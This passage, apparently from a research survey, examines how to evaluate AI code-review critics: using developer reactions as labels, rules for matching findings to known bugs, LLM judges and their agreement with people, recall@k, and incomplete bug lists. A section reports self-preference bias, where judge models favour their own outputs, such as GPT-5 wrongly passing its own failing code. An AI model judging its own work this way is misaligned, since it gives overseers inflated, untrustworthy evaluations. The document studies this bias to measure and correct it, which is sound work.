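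The developer who wrote the code may not be an independent judge either. Developers at OpenAI often use Codex to make the requested change, and the same underlying model both reviews and generates the code. If a developer passes the comment to Codex and accepts whatever comes back, the "reaction" is largely the model's own response to its comment.

What developers write in reply tells more than whether they changed the code. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit in 239 public projects. They sorted a sample by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest:

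| Developer's response | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected: deliberate trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected: personal preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected: no such fault | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected: already dealt with | 822 | 2.6% |
| Rejected: outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |

CodeRabbit's precision is 36.4% if only accepted comments count as correct, and 60.0% if the trade-offs and preferences count too. Lin and colleagues classify these as valid comments that developers chose not to follow. In one case, CodeRabbit pointed out that a function didn't handle errors from a server, and the developer replied that the prototype wasn't meant to handle them. The observation was correct, but whether the omission is a bug depends on what the prototype is for.

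A developer accepting a comment doesn't prove that it identified a bug either. Lin and colleagues found that developers rejected 56.2% of comments about functionality and 56.7% of those about maintainability, so a developer's reaction is very weak evidence of which kind of problem a comment described. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* lists readability and maintainability alongside bugs as the issues that developers most often act on. Many code changes only tidy the code, and a set of reference bugs has to exclude them.

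The study began with 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, and only about 9% got a reply. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, or when a comment is interesting enough to discuss, so these percentages may not hold for the comments without replies.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), the largest benchmark of this kind, analysed more than 500,000 public pull requests, covering 18 AI review tools. For each pull request, a language model lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer addressed afterwards, then matches the two lists. A suggestion without a match counts as a false positive, and an addressed problem without a match counts as a miss. The benchmark had to drop more than half of the pull requests because they showed no human activity after the review. It also uses only pull requests that developers eventually merged.

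As a check, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how the developer had reacted, and found that 60.7% of them identified real issues. Across 11 tools, the rankings by expert judgement and by developer action had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. So developers' reactions are a reasonable guide to which tools write more accurate comments, and they can also show when a tool changes. Of the eight sudden shifts the benchmark detected in tools' scores, five coincided with updates that the vendors had announced.

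Its recall figures are much harder to interpret, because the list of bugs depends partly on what the tool under test reports. If a tool reports two bugs, and the developer fixes both and changes nothing else, the tool's recall on that pull request is 100%, even if ten other bugs remain. Zhang and colleagues also scored the tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed the issues. The resulting precision rankings agreed fairly well with those based on developer reactions, but the recall rankings did not reliably agree. The researchers had expected this, since a problem that a developer leaves for later counts in the experts' list but not in the one based on developer reactions.

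An evaluator can still use developers' reactions to comments to find candidates for a test set. A comment that led to a code change is worth a closer look, and the change shows what the developer thought was wrong. The candidate becomes a reference bug once a person has described the fault and, where possible, confirmed it by running the code.

### How model-made bugs differ from human ones

Real model outputs take more work to label than old bug fixes, and the extra work is justified only if models make different mistakes from people. Some of their mistakes are unusual. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 bugs made by three early code models into ten patterns. In one, the "hallucinated object", the code relies on something that doesn't exist. In another, the model adds something nobody requested. For example, when OpenAI's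 original Codex model was asked for a function that returns a program's command-line flags, it wrote one that returned them in alphabetical order, which made the answer wrong. Tambon and colleagues remark that a human developer would rarely do this.

These models are several generations old, and a current agent that runs its own code should catch most references to things that don't exist. Other patterns are likely to last longer. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases the hardest to diagnose. The survey also describes these as more like the mistakes that developers make. As the crude errors disappear, the remaining model-made bugs may therefore look more like human ones.

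Larger comparisons have found different kinds of flaws in human and model code, but they count warnings from static analysers (programs that check code against fixed rules without running it) rather than confirmed bugs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human functions with model-written versions of the same functions. The models' code had more assignment errors, unused elements and leftover debugging code, while the human code had more tangled control flow and badly handled errors. A follow-up, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), compared 787,562 pairs of functions in three languages. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. In Python and Java they had more security warnings, and more severe ones, but in C the human code had more of the severe memory-safety warnings.

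An unused variable is seldom a bug, and some of the rules flag code that works, such as a function with too many nested blocks. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the models wrote each function from its short description, while the human versions had developed over time in real projects. A developer who has spent years handling odd cases will write longer and more tangled code than a model whose description doesn't mention them. The results support the view that the two kinds of code differ, but they don't show which real bugs a critic should expect in each.

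Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, found considerable overlap between developers' and models' bugs of one important kind. They collected 212 cases in which a developer's change completed its task but introduced a defect that somebody fixed later. They gave eleven models the original task and ran the tests from both the original change and the later fix. The models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. They therefore left in the behaviour that needed fixing in about three quarters of their otherwise successful attempts. When told about the defect, the models resolved 91.2% of cases, so the later tests were not unreasonable.

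In one of these cases, a developer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a self-contained Python installation, and relied on a marker file that one popular kind of installation doesn't create. A person or model that knows only the task could easily make the same omission, so human bug-fix history should be a fair source of tests for omissions like this. It can't show how well a critic catches unrequested additions or other errors that people seldom make, and Patel and colleagues' tests don't cover those either.

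Newer commit history will contain more model-written code, but perhaps fewer bugs from that code than one would expect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had made the last commit to a file before a human bug fix. Claude Code had made that commit only 0.33 times as often as its overall share of commits would predict, and two other agents 0.38 and 0.56 times as often. The agents may have introduced fewer bugs, but the figures count only human fixes, so they would also be low if developers let agents fix their own mistakes. Either way, an evaluator who collects human fixes will get relatively few model-made bugs.

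Much model-written code also lacks review comments in which a person says what is wrong with it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place.

Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) considered it infeasible to collect natural model errors at scale, because public code rarely records who or what wrote it and private code is hard to access. For *Tricky²*, they instead had models plant bugs on purpose. Their objection holds for code found in the wild, but evaluators who run the agents themselves know where every line came from, as with the agent patches in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They are limited instead by the time of people who can describe what is wrong with each patch.

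## Deciding whether a critique found the known bug

Whoever plants a bug can record the exact line, the original text and the altered text, so a program can do much of the matching. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a points system for 150 planted errors. A finding earned 3 points for naming the right line or 1 for a line within five of it, up to 4 for sharing words with the record of the error, and 1 for the right error type. A finding needed at least 2 points to count as a match, so one that named the right line counted even if it described a different problem.

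A natural bug usually comes with an issue report that describes a symptom and a fix that shows one remedy. Someone still has to decide whether a critique refers to the same bug, and the rule they use can change a score by more than 20 percentage points.

### Four matching rules

In the shop example, the function charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars, which should ship free. The table shows which of four invented findings would get credit under each rule, from the loosest rule to the strictest.

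| Finding | Same verdict | Same file or line | Similar meaning | Same root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The receipt page prints the wrong date." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "This comparison crashes if the order has no total." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "This function may charge some customers for shipping by mistake." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The comparison leaves out orders of exactly 50 dollars, which should ship free." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

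Under the same-verdict rule, the critic only has to say that the change is faulty. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a correct verdict was given for the right reason. On 31 pull requests with security flaws, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. The gap was widest where the flaw was a missing check: CodeRabbit blocked 9 of those 14 pull requests and identified the flaw in 3. One pull request let users reach data from another project by supplying that project's identifier. A reviewer blocked it because of how the program displayed secrets, and fixing that would have left the other project's data exposed.

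A program can easily check location, so evaluators often use it as a first filter. Kumar and colleagues automatically accepted a finding if it named the right file, came within five lines of the bug and had a compatible type. If only the file matched, they passed the finding to a language model, which could also give half credit. The automatic step settled about 70% of cases.

Similarity of meaning is hard to measure. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for building Telegram bots. A reviewer noticed that the code accessed the contents of a keyboard's first row before checking that it was a row, so the input `[1]` would cause an error. Codex reported the same fault in other words. On a scale of 0 to 100, the two comments scored 0, 7 and 21 on three measures of shared wording. They scored 55 on a comparison of embeddings, which represent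 the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Similarity can also be misleadingly high. In the tests of SecPRBench, critics often wrote almost the same finding about a faulty change and its repaired version.

SecPRBench therefore uses the root-cause rule. Yang and colleagues credit a finding only if it explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which safety condition the code violates. The wording and the cited line may differ from the reference, and the critic doesn't have to show how to exploit the flaw. Meeting this rule is much more demanding than describing a symptom. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that when models recognised code as faulty, they nearly always described the symptom correctly but matched the recorded bug type much less often.

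### How much the rule changes the score

Under the root-cause rule, the eight models tested on SecPRBench found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the 265 flaws. They missed a flaw 779 times in total. In 68% of these misses, the critic had reported a problem in a file that held the flaw or was needed to explain it, but had argued for a different mechanism. Counting those misses as hits gives an estimate of each score under a same-file rule, assuming that every credited finding was also in the right file:

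| Critic | Recall, same root cause | Estimated recall, same file |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 91% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 80% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 80% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 74% |

The average rises from 63% to 88%, and some large differences almost vanish. Sonnet 5 is 17 points behind GPT-6 sol under the root-cause rule but only about one point behind under the same-file rule.

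The same-file rule would also credit 75% of the reviews of repaired code, where the flaw no longer exists. It mostly measures whether a critic complains about a file in the diff. The critics failed to open any relevant file in only 1.5% of misses, but this is weak evidence about their ability to search, since the diff nearly always included those files.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across six strong models on CRBugBench, which covers ordinary bugs. The critics inspected the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported a problem in it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%.

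The 68% figure depends on correct matching decisions, and the SecPRBench team did not recheck all of those rejections. A reference that is too narrow would turn correct diagnoses into misses. This might help explain why all eight critics were scored as missing the same 23 flaws, when fewer than one such flaw would be expected if their errors were independent. For nearly all 23, at least four critics reported findings. The flaws may simply be hard to find, but the team also lists overly strict criteria and shared judging errors as possible reasons.

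### A disputed case in curl

In one SecPRBench task, a nine-line change to the download tool curl introduced this sequence:

1. A connection owns a block of memory.
2. A request stores a pointer to a path inside that block, without making its own copy.
3. The program closes the connection and frees the block.
4. The request still holds the pointer, and using it reads memory that may now contain something else.

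Programmers call this a use-after-free. All eight critics reported a problem in the right file, so the same-file rule would credit all eight. However, four said the program leaked the block, meaning it never freed the memory, which is nearly the opposite fault. A developer who believed them would add code to free the block, and the request would still point to freed memory. The three GPT critics described the line as a logic bug.

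GLM 5.3 came closest to finding the bug. It identified that the request's path pointed into memory owned by the connection, but described this as a leak and a future hazard, not a live use-after-free. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, gave credit for this. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and the team agreed with Opus after checking manually.

In another curl task, the program failed to clear an old web address when a user reset a setting. A critic identified the missing reset but described the result as a dangling pointer and cited a different piece of code. This time Opus gave credit, Sonnet refused it, and the team again agreed with Opus. Both critics got part of the mechanism right and part wrong, so even under the strictest rule, someone has to decide which part was essential.

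### Two ways to build a judge

Because reading thousands of critiques takes too long, most evaluators use a language model as the judge. For SecPRBench, the judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which sees the reference description, the critique and an excerpt of the change. It works in three steps:

1. It writes three to six conditions that distinguish the known flaw from similar ones nearby.
2. It checks whether at least one finding meets those conditions.
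3. It checks that the flaw is present in the code under review and that nothing there prevents it.

Writing the conditions before assessing the critique should make it harder for a persuasive finding to change the standard. The last step is for findings that accurately describe the old bug in code that already contains the fix.

CRBugBench instead uses a panel of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Each model compares every finding with the reference bug, and the majority decides whether they match. If one model accepts or rejects matches unusually often, the other two can outvote it, but the panel can't correct an error that two of them share.

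To measure a judge's reliability, evaluators usually report how often it agrees with people or with another judge. Raw agreement can be high by luck: if two judges each give credit to a random 90% of critiques, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

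On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the CRBugBench panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.89 on 40 samples. On SecPRBench, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 critiques. Each gave credit to about 68% of them, so they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa is about 0.93.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes. The three CRBugBench judges agreed more closely with one another (0.95, on a version of kappa for several raters) than they did, as a panel, with people. In CodeReviewBench, where the judge matches a tool's suggestions to the developer's later actions, Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 between judge models but 0.71 between the judge and experts.

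Some matching tasks are also hard for people. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had three experienced developers label 60 reviews. The model judge matched the majority label on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The study also ran three judge models on the same critiques. They ranked the critics in mostly the same order but gave different absolute scores, and recall was lowest with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge for eight of the nine critics. Recall figures from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even on the same bugs.

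### What a small audit can establish

A kappa of 0.89 on 40 samples corresponds to about two disagreements. With so few samples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. The audit is large enough to rule out a very unreliable judge, but too small to show whether one critic's lead of three or four points over another is real.

SecPRBench checked 50 verdicts by hand, with help from a language model. Opus and Sonnet had disagreed on 25 of them, and the check supported Opus in 21. The other 25 were a random sample of verdicts on which the two judges agreed, and the check supported all of them. SecPRBench rightly doesn't combine the two halves into one accuracy figure, because disagreements made up half of the sample but only 3% of all verdicts.

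The cases where the judges agreed leave the most room for undetected error. If Opus is wrong in 4 of every 25 disagreements, only about 11 of the 67 verdicts there would be wrong. All 25 of the agreed verdicts that were checked were correct, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, which would mean more than 250 wrong verdicts among the other 2,076. The team would need to check more agreed verdicts to narrow that range.

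In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two annotators labelled a sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them on 48 and had wrongly rejected the other two. The study also verified every match the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake. This works well when matches are rare, because there are few accepted findings to check. Wrongly rejected findings could be caught only in the sample, so the reported recall is more likely to be too low than too high.

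### When the judge is also a contestant

Opus 5.5 judged the critiques in SecPRBench and was also one of the models being scored. Sonnet 5, which was also scored, drafted most of the reference descriptions. A model might favour a critique written in its own style, or misread the code in the same way as the model that wrote the critique.

Studies of other tasks give good reason to worry that a judge may favour critiques written by its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

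Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that models favor their own output even on yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. Matching a finding to a written reference should therefore leave less room for taste but may not remove this bias. The researchers asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. When the code actually failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. It was right in 97% of all its decisions, so these errors were rare. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias on a separate set of instruction-following tasks but didn't remove it.

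In SecPRBench, a judge's bias toward its own critiques seems small. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as judge changed seven verdicts on Opus's own critiques, four in its favour and three against. Opus therefore gained one flaw out of 265, while GPT-6 sol gained eight from the same switch. However, both judges are Claude models, so the comparison can't reveal a shared preference for Claude critiques. A judge from a company with no critic in the test would be a better check, and the team has released the critiques so others can run one. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are both judges and critics, but neither can credit its own critique without a second vote.

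### Repaired code as a control

No critic received credit for finding the old flaw in any of SecPRBench's fixed companions, the repaired versions of the faulty changes. This result follows almost directly from the judge's instructions, which allow credit only if the critique describes the flaw and the flaw is present. Because the repair removed the flaw, even a critic that wrongly said it was still there would get no credit, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

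To measure false alarms, the evaluator would have to ask the judge only whether the critique claims that the old flaw exists. A yes would mean that the critique was correct if it reviewed the faulty version, or that it raised a false alarm if it reviewed the repaired one.

The companions still provide some evidence about diagnosis, because critics that understood the flaw were more likely to report nothing once it was fixed. When a critic's only finding on the faulty code was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when its only finding was wrong. When a critic missed the flaw but blamed one of the right files for the wrong reason, 89% of the reviews of the repaired version still reported a problem in one of those files. Many of these complaints apparently had little to do with the known flaw.

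### Turning the reviewer's comment into a test

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid judging prose altogether. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, checks whether a critique helps a coding agent fix the problem that a human reviewer had raised:

1. A language model turns the reviewer's comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes on the code as later corrected.
2. The critic reviews the original code without seeing the comment or the test.
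3. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, revises the code using the critique.
4. The test runs on the revised code, and the critic gets credit if it passes.

In the Telegram example, Codex's critique led the agent to write a revision that passed, despite the low similarity scores. Across 234 tests from 184 pull requests, Claude Code's critiques led to a pass 32.1% of the time, Devin's 24.8%, PR-Agent's 23.1% and Codex's 20.1%.

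Test results are easier to reproduce than a judge's opinion, but a test can require a particular fix. In one case, a program stored a list of column names in a field that allowed 200 characters for each. The reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code also objected to the limit but suggested raising it to 400, and the revised code failed because the test checked for the word `TextField`. A language-model judge found that the two comments raised the same concern. Zhang and colleagues prefer the test's result, since a higher limit only postpones the problem. But the judge's verdict is a better measure of whether the critic found the bug.

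Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code in this way instead of running it. On the 42 tests that do run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%. On the tests that inspect its text, Claude Code scored 30.7% and Codex 16.1%, so Claude Code's overall lead over Codex comes entirely from these tests.

The second agent adds noise of its own. It may misunderstand a correct critique, or fix the problem without any help from the critique. Let *r* be the share of bugs that the critic identifies, *a* the chance that the agent passes the test after a correct finding, and *u* the chance that it passes anyway. Then:

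pass rate = r × a + (1 − r) × u

If *a* were 70% and *u* were 10%, a critic that finds 40% of bugs would get a pass rate of 34%, and one that finds 50% would get 40%. Using the agent would therefore reduce a ten-point difference between the critics to six points. An evaluator could estimate *u* by giving the agent an empty critique.

To limit failures by the agent, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases that it could fix when given the human reviewer's comment. This filter cut the benchmark from 339 pull requests to 184 and guaranteed the 100% score listed for human reviewers. It also removed problems that are hard to repair, some of which may also be hard to find.

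### Limiting the number of findings

A longer critique has more chances to mention the known bug. If each finding had an independent 10% chance of matching it, a critic that wrote three findings would match the bug 27% of the time, and one that wrote ten would match it 65% of the time. Judging errors also favor longer critiques. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated findings, a critic that misses the bug has a 4% chance of false credit with two findings and 18% with ten.

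Recall@k limits this advantage because it ignores everything after the first *k* findings. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues ran several critics with both a standard prompt and one that asked for a more comprehensive list. These are averages over the two halves of the public benchmark:

| Critic and prompt | Findings per critique | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
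| Claude Opus 5, standard | 6.3 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5, comprehensive | 10.0 | 43% | 62% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, standard | 2.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, comprehensive | 4.7 | 40% | 59% | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, standard | 3.1 | 37% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, comprehensive | 4.6 | 38% | 57% | 63% | 66% |

With the standard prompt, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 3 points at recall@1 but by 18 at recall@10. Much of the larger lead arises because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after about three findings. Asking it for more cuts Opus 5's lead at recall@5 from 14 points to 8. A limit of *k* findings stops a critic from gaining by writing more than *k*, but a critic that writes fewer is still at a disadvantage. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should also ask every critic for at least *k* findings.

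SecPRBench's main score has no such limit. Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of the flaws when it ran inside Anthropic's Defending Code, a set of tools and instructions for security review, and 73.8% in ordinary use on the same tasks. With Defending Code, it also wrote 8.4 findings per review instead of 2.5. The gain seems to come from the longer list rather than a better first guess, since the first finding identified at most 54.6% of the flaws in either setting. That figure is an upper limit because the judge gave one verdict per critique and didn't always say which finding had earned it. Measuring recall@k requires a separate verdict on each finding, as in CRBugBench.

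The right value of *k* depends on how many findings developers will read. A team that reads only the top finding should use recall@1, while a security team checking a critical change may be willing to read ten. But recall@k doesn't penalize false alarms, so a critic with fewer than *k* findings can add guesses until it reaches *k* without lowering its score.

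## Bugs that nobody has listed

To penalize false alarms, an evaluator has to know which findings are wrong, and the list of reference bugs isn't enough to tell. Suppose the change to the invented shop's shipping charges has a second bug that crashes the checkout when a customer empties the basket. Nobody at the shop has noticed the crash, so the list contains only the wrong charge on orders of exactly 50 dollars. If a critic reports the crash, it is marked as a false alarm. A critic that finds only the shipping bug scores 100% on recall, even though it missed half of the bugs in the change.

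Both errors happen because a natural bug is listed only if somebody noticed it. Sets of planted bugs have the same problem unless the surrounding code has no other bugs. How much this distorts the scores depends on how many bugs are missing from the list.

### How much human reviewers leave out

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, took 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. They first extracted the issues that human reviewers had raised, which came to 391. Then they had six models review the same pull requests and gave the resulting 2,145 comments to 80 software engineers. At least two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled the disagreements. This brought the list to 1,505 issues:

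| Who found the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers only | 360 |
| Human reviewers and at least one model | 31 |
| Models only | 1,114 |

The human reviewers had therefore raised 26% of the issues on the longer list. Their share of all the issues in the code is probably even lower, because the longer list is probably incomplete too. Each of these pull requests had at least two review comments on the code, so reviewers may raise even fewer issues in a typical one. The engineers classed 709 of the issues as code defects and 53 as security vulnerabilities, but most of the rest concern readability and maintainability rather than bugs.

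Bugs missing from the old list greatly lower a critic's measured precision. If a critic writes 100 findings, 40 of them real, and the old list contains 26% of the real issues, about 10 findings will match the list. The critic's precision will then appear to be 10% instead of 40%. A true precision of 40% is realistic, since the most precise critic in the AACR-Bench tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, matched the longer list with 39.9% of its findings.

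Even 10% may be too high, because it holds only if critics and people tend to find the same issues. Of the 1,145 real issues that the six models found, only 31 (2.7%) were on the human list. At that rate, a critic with 40 real findings would have about one on the list and an apparent precision of 1%. The overlap may be this small partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for duplicates only among comments on the same block of changed lines.

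An incomplete list also leaves recall almost unconstrained. Let *s* be the share of all bugs that are on the list, *K* the critic's recall on those, and *U* its recall on the rest. Then:

overall recall = s × K + (1 − s) × U

If 26% of the bugs are listed (*s*) and the critic finds 72% of those (*K*), its overall recall could be anywhere from 19%, if it finds none of the unlisted bugs, to 93%, if it finds them all. The benchmark score alone can't narrow this range because it doesn't depend on *U*, the share of unlisted bugs the critic finds.

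### When models help to write the list

Adding confirmed model findings to the list reduces both errors, but Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, object that such a list can't test a critic on bugs that models fail to identify. If the human reviewers and all six models missed a certain kind of bug, it stays off the list no matter how many engineers check the comments.

The longer list may also favour the models that supplied it, because a model tends to find the same bugs again. In *PROBE*, a benchmark in which agents search whole projects for bugs, an average of 57% to 63% of one run's findings, depending on the model, appeared again in another run of the same model. Different models overlap much less. Only 118 of the 1,145 model-found issues in AACR-Bench, or about 10%, came from more than one model. If two equally good critics each report 100 real bugs, the one whose earlier output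 went into the list might get credit for 60 of them because it had found them before, while the other gets credit only for bugs that others had already found.

All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested had also supplied issues, so the published scores can't show how large this advantage is. An evaluator can measure it by scoring each critic again without the issues that only its own model supplied.

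### Bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that escaped them

CRBugBench uses no bugs supplied by models. Its best critic, Claude Opus 5, had an overall recall of 71.9%, with 79.6% on bugs that reviewers caught before the merge and 64.2% on bugs they missed. On a benchmark built only from review comments, the model's recall would therefore have been almost eight points higher.

All ten models that Yang and colleagues tested with the standard prompt show the same gap, which ranges from 15 to 23 points. Wrong labels among the escaped bugs could explain most of it for Opus 5, as the earlier calculation showed, but not for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 70.0% of the caught bugs and 46.6% of the escaped ones. Even if 15% of the escaped bugs have wrong labels, its corrected recall on the rest is only about 55%, so bugs that people overlook when reading a change seem to be harder for models too.

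Somebody eventually found even the escaped bugs. If a critic's recall is lower on bugs that surfaced only in use than on bugs that a reviewer noticed, it may be lower still on bugs that have never surfaced. There is no direct evidence of this, because recall can be measured only on known bugs.

Human reviewers score 50% on CRBugBench only because the set contains equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that escaped them. With 800 caught bugs and 200 escaped ones, they would have scored 80%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their pipeline had found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but those numbers also depend on the sampling. About a tenth of the review threads they sampled described bugs, and about half of the fixes they sampled repaired a bug. Applied to all 472,039 threads and to the 57,725 fixes with a substantial bug report, these rates suggest roughly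 47,000 caught bugs and 29,000 escaped ones, so humans would score 62%. If all 195,075 apparent fixes were used instead, they would score about a third. These estimates are crude because the sampling wasn't proportional.

The study's figure of 82.1% for a human reviewer and Opus 5 combined depends on the same choice. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares language models with the security company Snyk's own scanner, is a more extreme case. The scanner has 100% recall for every type of flaw because its own findings defined the reference set.

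### Estimating the total from an overlap

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose they catch 40 deer, mark them and release them. Later they catch 50 deer, and 10 of these have marks. If one fifth of the second catch is marked, then probably about one fifth of the whole population is, so there are about 200 deer. This is capture-recapture, and in its simplest form the estimate is

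N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both. A large overlap suggests that few animals remain unseen.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam et al., 2001) explains how the method applies to software inspection, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. The defects that the first inspector finds are the marked animals, and the second inspector recaptures some of them. This requires no planted defects, unlike the version Mills proposed in 1972, which used them as the marked animals. Critics of Mills's version argued that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

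The formula assumes that the set of defects doesn't change between the two searches, which is true of a fixed piece of code. It also assumes that the inspectors work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. One inspector may be better than the other, as long as the advantage applies equally to all defects.

For a code critic, human reviewers can be the first inspector and the critic the second. Rearranging the formula then gives

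n₂ ÷ N = m ÷ n₁

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of bugs by assuming that the critic's recall on all bugs equals its recall on the bugs that the reviewers found. This requires the critic to find unlisted bugs as often as listed ones, which is in doubt. An evaluator therefore can't use the method to check whether recall on known bugs is representative.

### A test on bugs whose number is known

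CRBugBench makes it possible to see how far the assumption fails, because it records which bugs the reviewers missed. For every 100 bugs in the public set, reviewers caught 50, Opus 5 found 71.9, and both found 39.8 (79.6% of 50). The estimate is 50 × 71.9 ÷ 39.8, or 90.3, although the set contains 100. The same calculation for other critics, from their results at five findings, comes out lower:

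| Critic | Found by critic | Found by both | Estimated total | Missed by both: estimate | Missed by both: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9 | 39.8 | 90.3 | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.3 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 | 35.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 76.7 | 15.2 | 38.5 |

The 10% error in the total matters because an evaluator wants to know how many bugs remain unseen, and the estimate for Opus 5 includes fewer than half of those. Changing the arbitrary half-and-half mix of caught and escaped bugs would not fix the method. With 30 caught bugs and 70 escaped ones in every 100, the estimate for Opus 5 would be about 86, and with the proportions reversed it would be about 94.

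Bad labels could explain much of the shortfall for Opus 5. If only 92.5 of every 100 bugs are valid and all the invalid ones are among the escaped bugs, then the estimate of 90.3 would be nearly right. The other three estimates would still be too low.

### Why two searchers miss the same bugs

The likeliest reason for the shortfall is that some bugs are hard for everybody. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and that reviewers and critic each find 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, independently of each other:

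| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by reviewers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by the critic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 61 |

The estimate is right for each group separately but far too low for the two combined. Nearly all of the overlap between the searches is easy bugs, so the searches appear to have covered most of the program. Earlier researchers therefore suggested sorting defects into groups of similar difficulty, but that requires the evaluator to know how hard each bug is to find.

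Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers combined the inspectors into groups of different sizes and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and one set of review comments plus one critic amount to only two. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others and uses the number of inspectors who found each one.

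All eight models missed 23 of the 265 SecPRBench flaws, which is much stronger evidence of shared difficulty. If the models' errors were independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, which ranged from 22% to 67.5%. That product is about 0.02%, so the expected number of such flaws is about 0.05. Thirteen of the 23 are logic errors, and nine are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Part of the excess could come from the possible scoring errors mentioned earlier or, as Yang and colleagues caution, from training data the models share.

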